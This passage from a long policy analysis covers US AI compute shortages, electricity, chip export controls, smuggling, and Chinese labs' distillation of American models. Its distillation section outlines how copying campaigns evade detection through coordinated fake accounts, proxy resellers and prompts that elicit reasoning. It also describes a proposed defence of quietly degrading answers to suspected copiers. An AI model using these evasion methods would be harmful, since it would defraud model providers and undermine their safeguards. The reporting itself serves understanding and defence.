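Four days after the Times story, Lehane (2026) wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both houses of Congress. He asked them to treat the shortage as a lasting problem that a single payment would not solve. He called for "strategic compute", meaning chips, data centers, energy and technical staff that the government controls and can use at once. He argued that officials have to secure computing power before they know exactly what they will run on it, because models improve within months and data centers take much longer to build. He cited Venado as a rare case in which the government had done this. He did not name a sum.

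Lehane compared strategic compute with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the crude oil that the government has stored since the 1970s in case supply is cut. The comparison works in one respect, because chips, like oil, are hard to buy in a crisis, when everyone wants them. The Pentagon could try to take over commercial data centers in an emergency, as Trump's advisers suggested in 2025, but those centers lack the security for classified work.

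In other respects, chips are very different from oil, which keeps for decades. Nvidia usually releases a better chip every year. Venado opened in 2024, and by May 2026 its chips were already a generation behind those that the newest ChatGPT models required. Idle chips would therefore be a poor investment. Lehane acknowledged the differences and asked for computing power that the government could keep renewing, which would mean paying for new equipment every few years.

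OpenAI also had a commercial reason to write. Its newest models could not run on the agencies' old chips, it had no contract with the NSA, and Anthropic was about to sign one. New chips would remove one obstacle to selling to the spy agencies. Still, the shortage was real, as Mahmood had said two months earlier and government officials confirmed to the Times.

### How far electricity limits the United States and China

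China's advantage in electricity is large and growing. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). In its current five-year plan, China aims to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, two-thirds of it renewable.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2024 | 429 gigawatts | 51 gigawatts |
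| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours | About 4.4 trillion kilowatt-hours |
| Further capacity, 2026 to 2030 | 1,500 gigawatts planned | 500 gigawatts if the country met OpenAI's target |

The capacity figures exaggerate the difference in usable power. Capacity is the most a plant can produce, and more than 350 of the 429 gigawatts China added in 2024 were wind and solar. A Chinese solar farm averages perhaps 15 percent of its capacity over a year. Much of China's electricity also goes to its manufacturing sector, which is far larger than America's. Even so, China has enough electricity for many more data centers than it has chips to fill, and it has only about a tenth of the world's recent AI computing power.

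For now, chips limit China much more than electricity does. Buchanan and his co-author, Tantum Collins, call China's inability to make advanced AI chips in large quantities its "one devastating disadvantage", which American export controls make worse. Plentiful electricity compensates for some of this, because a company that can afford the power can make up for less efficient chips by running more of them. If China made or bought enough good chips, its electricity would become a serious advantage. Elon Musk expects this to happen eventually and predicts that China will have far more computing power than any other country.

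In the United States, the difficulty is getting power to a particular place by a particular date. The International Energy Agency estimates that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and waiting times for critical grid parts have doubled in three years. The country does not make enough transformers and imports some from China. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has called power the "single biggest constraint" on AI. Chips are also scarce. Anthropic had outages in 2026 and had to ration access to Claude at busy times, which the Times attributed to the chip shortage.

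The national totals are less alarming than the phrase "electron gap" suggests. Fifty gigawatts over the three years from mid-2025 is about 17 a year, a third of what the country added in 2024. Some of the 2024 capacity replaced old plants or produces power only when the sun shines, so the labs could not simply have used it all. American AI needs enough power for the chips American companies can buy, and faster grid connections would help with that more directly than a national target. It does not require the country to match China, and even OpenAI's target would have the US adding only a third as much capacity each year as China plans to.

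Delays could also push data centers abroad. Buchanan and Collins worry that American companies would train their most advanced models in the Gulf states, where a government angry with Washington could switch off the power. This risk is a better security argument for building quickly at home than the size of China's grid, because it would exist even if China were not competing.

### Household electricity bills

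Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* explains two ways data centers can raise other people's electricity bills. Data centers often need new power lines and substations, and utilities may spread the cost over all their customers. They also compete for the available electricity, which pushes up the price. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI calls on U.S. to build 100 gigawatts of additional power-generating capacity* linked recent US price rises to AI.

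Anthropic has promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centers cause. OpenAI says its sites can use less power when demand peaks, or return power to the grid. Both companies also argue that more power plants would make electricity cheaper for everyone. Buchanan and Collins agree that companies should pay for the expansion, but think the government has to let them build on a reasonable schedule.

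A company can pay for a substation fairly easily, because the utility knows what it cost. Calculating how much one data center has raised the market price of electricity across a region is much harder, so the value of Anthropic's promise depends on who does the calculation. A utility may also build for a data center that closes early or never opens. The utility's other customers could then have to pay, unless the developer has agreed in advance to cover the cost even in those cases.

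### Local opposition

Residents usually object to data centers through local zoning boards. Anthropic's plan for federal land would move many zoning decisions from local boards to federal agencies, where residents have much less influence, particularly if the agency has declared the project important to national security. Federal reviews do consider environmental harm, and Anthropic argued that choosing sites carefully would keep the effects on nearby communities small.

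Trump has dismissed opponents of data centers. TechSpot reported that in September 2026 he said communities should oppose them only if they want to "end up being backwards and poor", and promised that the companies would make "massive contributions" to the places where they build. He did not say how much they would contribute or who would enforce the promise. Congress has been more cautious, at least about data centers on military bases. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that in June the House added language to its defence spending bill requiring scrutiny of proposals to build them there.

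### Public risk and private profit

The labs are asking for public help with projects whose profits will go to their owners. The risk to taxpayers depends on the form of the help. A faster permit costs the treasury almost nothing, although it may burden neighbours in other ways. A tax credit reduces federal revenue whether or not the project succeeds. With a loan guarantee, the public pays the lender if the borrower defaults, but gets no share of the profits if the borrower does well.

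OpenAI ran into this objection in November 2025, when its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for data centers. Friar soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout and said that if one lab failed, others would take its place. Altman's denial did not cover the requests in Lehane's October letter for a tax credit for data centers and loan guarantees for the manufacturers that supply them. The July order had also directed agencies to offer loan guarantees to data center projects.

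OpenAI replies that the whole country would benefit. It estimated in an internal analysis that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to economic growth over three years. But a company that wants subsidies has an incentive to produce a high estimate, and investors were already putting up most of the money without a guarantee. The case for public spending is stronger when the government gets something it can use. The government would own or use the chips for the intelligence agencies, while a subsidised commercial data center would mostly serve a lab's paying customers, including those whose work is unrelated to national security.

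## How the United States restricts China's access to AI chips

Chips limit China's AI industry more than electricity does, partly because of American policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips are too powerful to export to China without a licence. It has revised its rules repeatedly since 2022, sometimes because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built a product just below the limits, and sometimes because Chinese companies had found another way to use chips they could not buy.

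### How a chip comes under control

BIS ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An AI chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same for both. Manufacturers often advertise speeds twice as high by assuming the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, but BIS does not count that gain.

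Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, can do 296 trillion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold | Memory bandwidth |
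|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 330 percent | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 330 percent | 4.8 terabytes per second |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 49 percent | 4.0 terabytes per second |

Less powerful chips can also be controlled because of their performance density, which Timewell (2026), a Japanese consultancy, defines as TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without this test, a company could replace one large chip with several small ones, each below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 is controlled if its density is at least 1.6 per square millimetre, and one with a TPP of 1,600 if its density is at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under both limits. It is an H100 with many of its processing units disabled, so it is as large as an H100 but has a density of only 2.9.

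These lower limits explain why the think tank IFP puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the threshold, which is correct for the 1,600 threshold but not for 4,800. The main threshold also covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which exceeded it by 10 percent. Nvidia made a slower version for China but never fully locked it, so buyers could restore the original speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*.

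TPP also leaves out memory. When a model answers a question, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and the H20 does this faster than the H100. The H20 is therefore much better at running models than its TPP suggests, although still poor for training them.

### Licences, the Entity List and chipmaking equipment

When a company applies for a licence under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to approve. Under "case-by-case" review, BIS has no default answer. An administration can therefore loosen or tighten policy a great deal without changing any threshold. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those made for Nvidia in Taiwan.

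The Entity List names particular companies. Suppliers need a licence to sell them items under American jurisdiction, which can include ordinary products. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the Chinese chip designer Sophgo and its affiliates, for example, partly because it saw a risk that they would pass chips to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. BIS can list a company quickly because it does not have to give notice or prove a crime. But the people behind a listed company can set up another one, which officials then have to find.

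China could escape these limits by making better chips itself, so the United States also restricts the machines and components needed to make them. In December, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment, some foreign-made products, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. These controls depend on allies, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that American controls have usually been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, so foreign suppliers can take the business that American suppliers give up.

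### From the first controls to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its October 2022 controls by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. The original limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same processing power. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these limits with the current ones, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

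About a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, most of them versions with reduced performance, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. At the time, the controls were lowering the quality of China's chips much more than their number.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. It also covered the weights of some advanced models. Chip companies and several friendly governments objected, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

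This led exporters to ask whether an older requirement still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies even outside China, and Biden's officials had moved that requirement into the Diffusion Rule. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the requirement still applied. It also told legitimate data center operators that they could keep using chips they already had, at least for now.

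Trump's policy on sales in China changed several times. His administration restricted the H20 in spring 2025, then let sales resume in August if Nvidia paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. This was a strange condition for a security control, because the payment did not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military. Beijing then kept the H20 out and told Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. Some experts thought Beijing was bargaining for better chips.

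Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell the H200, and Trump agreed. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15 moved licences for the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the original threshold, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must also meet several conditions:

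- Shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.
- Exports may not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

The cap ties the number of chips China can buy to the number American customers have bought, a figure a seller can document. The condition on factory capacity is harder to check. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out that the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips draw on much of the same supply of memory and packaging, so during shortages, each H200 for China could mean fewer Blackwells for the United States and its allies.

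### The rule of November 19, 2026

By 2026 a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia, but could legally rent the same chips from a Malaysian data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, is mainly intended to close this gap.

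BIS restricted the chips that go into the data centers rather than declaring renting to be an export. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The same applies to Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can still approve them.

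The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 is rated at 15,832 TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, a tiny cluster by a frontier lab's standards, which would need roughly a megawatt of power. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several linked buildings. The customer could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected operators, but training a large model that way would be slow and difficult.

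The rule also covers a data center that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future purchases. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat. This exemption may be hard to police because the chips that run these systems can also train language models.

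Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high in these countries, and the commerce secretary can add others. Customers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company can keep expanding in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for a licence. The rule therefore gives American companies a commercial advantage as well as giving the US government more control. BIS threatened import restrictions and other measures against governments that tolerate evasion.

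The part on chip design concerns Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and need a foreign factory to make them. Factories already had to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer was a controlled AI chip, unless they could show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This will make it harder for a Chinese designer to order through a third country.

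BIS also formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It is taking comments until January 19, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access deals "contestable". The House bill on remote access, passed in January 2026, would make the policy harder for a later administration to undo, because it would be a law rather than a rule.

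The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had evidently taken the lead on a subject that is Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's responsibility.

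### Smuggling

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a country where sales are legal, then send them on to China with false papers. The Department of Justice (2026) said in November that it had charged 17 people in six investigations since Trump returned to office, over chips worth billions of dollars. In March 2026, for example, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with sending Nvidia-based servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The group allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse so that inspectors would think the real ones were still there. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

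If the allegation is right, even on-site inspections can fail. BIS cannot track individual chips on a large scale, and buyers can hide behind subsidiaries and intermediaries. Prosecutions are a poor guide to how much smuggling occurs because they cover only the smugglers the government catches.

In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks the chip industry and sells its data to investors and companies. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where it ships a product, while China records where the product was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure.

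Most of this gap could be legal trade, because the customs category includes ordinary servers. Price is a better clue to whether the servers contain AI chips. Those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary server but about right for one full of AI chips. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips, which would need roughly 0.44 gigawatts of power.

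The public figures therefore account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts, which also covers earlier years and depends on private sources. An average price cannot show which chips are inside, so the trade data is fallible, although SemiAnalysis calls it "infallible". But large-scale smuggling is now hard to deny. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he had come to believe that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

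### Remote access and the Megaspeed case

Renting chips abroad was the legal alternative, and Malaysia was the most important place for it. In *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, Parekh (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found huge Malaysian data centers supplying China's leading AI companies with Nvidia computing power. Parekh argues that the US government had largely chosen this system, and the argument has some merit. Under the old rules, the chips stayed outside China, American companies earned the money, and Washington could in principle cut off the supply later.

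Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, became the best-known case. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

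The New York Times reported on November 9, 2026, that the Commerce Department had stopped its own inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted investigators and said senior officials had agreed to it. Commerce officials denied that anyone senior had interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). The official timeline confirms that the case moved to the Justice Department but does not explain why BIS took another 17 months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

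BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on November 23, with a presumption of denial for licences. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim to have proved any. Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and prosecutors have not announced charges. One of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

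Nvidia has been a prominent opponent of tighter US controls on AI chip exports to China.

Officials were already working on the problem of Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad before the scandal. BIS was studying the practice by early August, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to it, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware) reported that a rule might reach the industry as early as September. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably made the rule come sooner and may have made it stricter, but it did not create the policy. Huang's return has not reversed the policy.

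The effects were quick. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for some data centers. Nanos and colleagues report that operators with Chinese tenants have been trying to sell their chips. They also point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

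### How large the compute gap could become

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, published on December 2, 2026, estimates how two policies would affect the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to computing power available to Chinese companies. The Chinese total includes what those companies rent abroad.

In the strict scenario, the government enforces the new limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. This doubles the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips but sends that business through large American cloud companies. The gap then peaks at 7 times in 2027 and shrinks. By 2030 the result also depends on how many good chips China can make for itself.

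| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Transactional policy | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every column, but the benefit in 2030 is much greater if Chinese production stays weak. Nvidia would object that the policy itself affects Chinese production. If controls cause rapid growth that sales would have prevented, the right comparison is between strict enforcement with fast growth and a transactional policy with slow growth. The US lead in 2030 is fivefold in both cases. Strict enforcement would still have provided a much larger lead in 2027, but the United States would have given up sales for no advantage in 2030.

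Both scenarios assume that the government can stop smuggling and uncontrolled renting, which it has never done. Goujon and Reynolds think an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two is more likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House will keep Trump from committing to either.

Other forecasts vary more widely. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would reduce the American compute advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips Chinese companies bought and how widely developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips can do and the H200 cannot. The conditions in the January rule are meant to keep the advantage from falling to the lower figure. A single number for the compute gap is not very informative unless readers know which policy and type of computing it is based on.

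### Anthropic's case and Nvidia's case

Anthropic and its allies argue that the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in compute before AI greatly speeds up its own development, and that selling chips to China now would help it keep up. Rhodium adds that Anthropic wants limits on how fast American labs develop their models, and that the United States could accept such limits only if China slowed down too. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy whose other half is building more computing power at home and with partners.

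Nvidia argues that China will get computing power whether or not it can buy Nvidia's chips. In the company's view, selling chips and software to Chinese developers brings in revenue and preserves some American influence, while blocking those sales would send the developers to Huawei, which could use the money to improve. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, regards AI that improves AI as another step in ordinary progress, so he sees little reason to give up a large market for a short-term lead.

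Each side has asked the government for what its business needs. Nvidia wanted to sell the H200 to China, and Trump allowed it in January. In May, Anthropic asked the government to close loopholes such as remote access. It got much of what it asked for in November, although no evidence shows that its request was decisive.

There is good evidence that controls hold back Chinese hardware. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the ratio could reach 17 by 2027, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, lags behind the H100 of 2022. Feith supports the controls, but the behaviour of Chinese companies also suggests that Huawei cannot supply enough good chips. They pay smugglers and rent data centers in Malaysia, and Moonshot had to turn away customers in July because it lacked compute.

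The evidence that controls hold back Chinese models is weaker. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the United States and its allies as dominant in chips and cloud computing but China as level with them in AI models. That rating is generous to China, whose best public models are some months behind, but the lead in models is plainly much smaller than the lead in hardware. Supporters of controls reply that China compensated by smuggling and renting chips, so nobody has yet tried the policy properly. The November rule will test that claim if the government enforces the rule.

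A smaller supply of chips also limits how many people can use a model, however good it is. Nathan Lambert, quoted by ICLE, a law and economics research group, sees this as a large part of the purpose of chip controls, because much less AI will run in China if they work. The controls could therefore slow the spread of AI through China's economy and armed forces even if Chinese models scored only slightly below American ones in tests.

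Nvidia is probably right that controls give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. But the Chinese government was trying to develop domestic chips long before 2022, and it rejected the H20 when the US government was willing to allow its sale. That weakens Nvidia's case, because Chinese companies are unlikely to stay dependent on its chips for long if their government wants them to stop buying. Sales would still supply China with better chips in the meantime.

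The choice therefore depends heavily on timing. ICLE cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson as a sceptic about the long-term effect of controls. If the most important advances take ten years or more, China will probably have built a capable chip industry by then. Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis article on smuggling, predicts that the restrictions will give China the long-run victory unless AI has a major effect soon. People who expect decisive advances by 2028 have good reason to support strict enforcement now, while those who expect them in the late 2030s have more reason to worry about what Huawei will be able to make by then.

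## Intelligence and legal action against Chinese AI developers

A Chinese lab that cannot buy enough chips can still use American models over the internet and train its own models on their answers. Chip controls do little to prevent this, so US officials and American labs have turned to other methods, which range from closing suspicious accounts to, at least in theory, sabotaging a rival's data center. The public evidence is much stronger for some of these methods than for others.

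| Action | Documented | Reported in the press | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distillation | Account bans, a White House memo and a public warning from three agencies | A plan, so far unused, to blacklist DeepSeek and other Chinese companies | Sanctions, under bills in both houses of Congress |
| Protecting labs from theft | The prosecution of a former Google engineer; federal offers of threat warnings and help with vetting | Limited sharing of information among labs | Legal protection for that sharing |
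| Gathering intelligence on Chinese labs | Government tests of Chinese models; Anthropic's findings from its own traffic | Tests of Claude Mythos for use against foreign networks | More collection on foreign AI projects |
| Sabotage | No confirmed American attack on a Chinese AI lab | Possibly the same Mythos tests, depending on their purpose | Threats to disable a rival's project |

### How distillation works

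To distil a model, engineers send it many questions or tasks, save its answers and train a weaker model on them. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

Answers that include their reasoning are the most useful for training another model, because the model can learn a method from worked steps. American labs therefore hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning, and Chinese labs have looked for ways to recover it.

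Each request in a copying campaign can look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, but a company testing a new product may also send many similar requests. Proxy services, which resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic does not offer it, including China, make detection harder by mixing copying requests with unrelated customers' traffic. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

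### The labs' accusations

Three American labs publicly reported misuse of their models in February 2026. OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, Lawfare reported. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

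In June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign. It accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September the company was accusing seven Chinese labs, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave figures for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those figures.

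| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

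The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The other two labs were MiniMax and SenseTime, which allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. This would have made its paid service look better than its models were, but it could not affect tests that outsiders run on downloaded weights.

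Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, account details and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. The accusations also support Anthropic's case for export controls. But the government has since made very similar accusations, and the labs have mostly either defended distillation in general or not replied.

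### What Washington has done

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent agencies a memo accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. He told agencies to share intelligence with the labs, help them improve their defences and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. The memo was a non-binding policy statement and, The Next Web noted, came with no sanctions. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the problem with other governments, in a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar.

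The government gave its fullest account of the distillation campaigns on September 8, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. It described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offered no direct evidence that Beijing had directed the campaigns.

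Some of the agencies' advice was conventional, such as watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. The agencies also suggested giving suspected copiers slightly worse answers without telling them. This could spoil the copiers' training data, and copiers who did not know would have no reason to switch accounts. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that if a lab made a mistake, an innocent customer would get worse answers and have no way to find out. For a hospital or an engineering company, that could be more harmful than an account ban, after which the customer would at least know to look for another supplier.

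Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on April 15, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess these attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The Lobby's page tracking the bill, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), shows no vote by the full House. In August, two Republican and two Democratic senators proposed a bill with the same aim, the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026).

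Existing law is poorly suited to the problem. A lab sells its model's answers to anyone who pays, so it can hardly claim them as trade secrets. American courts have also refused copyright to works with no human author. Using fake accounts and stolen credit cards is plainly illegal, but American prosecutors mostly cannot reach the people responsible. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology-policy think tank, therefore supports new legislation, but it warns that the House bill as drafted could discourage legitimate research, because academics often train small models on the answers of large ones.

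The administration has been slower to punish Chinese companies than to accuse them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The group extended well beyond companies accused of distillation and included the memory-chip maker CXMT. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had still not listed any company for distillation by mid-October. When Commerce listed an Alibaba subsidiary in November, it cited the risk that the subsidiary would divert chips (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, ChinaTechNews, 2026).

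A listing might not stop much copying. It restricts what suppliers can send to a company, and Chinese labs already face limits on the chips they need most. A lab that uses fake accounts could keep using them. Financial sanctions would be a greater threat to Alibaba, which does business around the world, than to a company like DeepSeek, which gives its models away. Tom Uren, a cybersecurity analyst, is pessimistic about the whole effort in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026).

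### China's response

China's Ministry of Commerce called the September accusations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In June, Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, had told the same newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic accused SenseTime and other companies three months later.

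The charge of a double standard has some force, because American labs trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Fortune (2026), reporting on the February accusations, noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. But that history does not excuse using false identities and stolen payment cards, or sending customers' private data to another company without telling them. The Chinese ministry defended distillation as a technique, but the American agencies had not criticised the technique itself.

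### How much distillation explains

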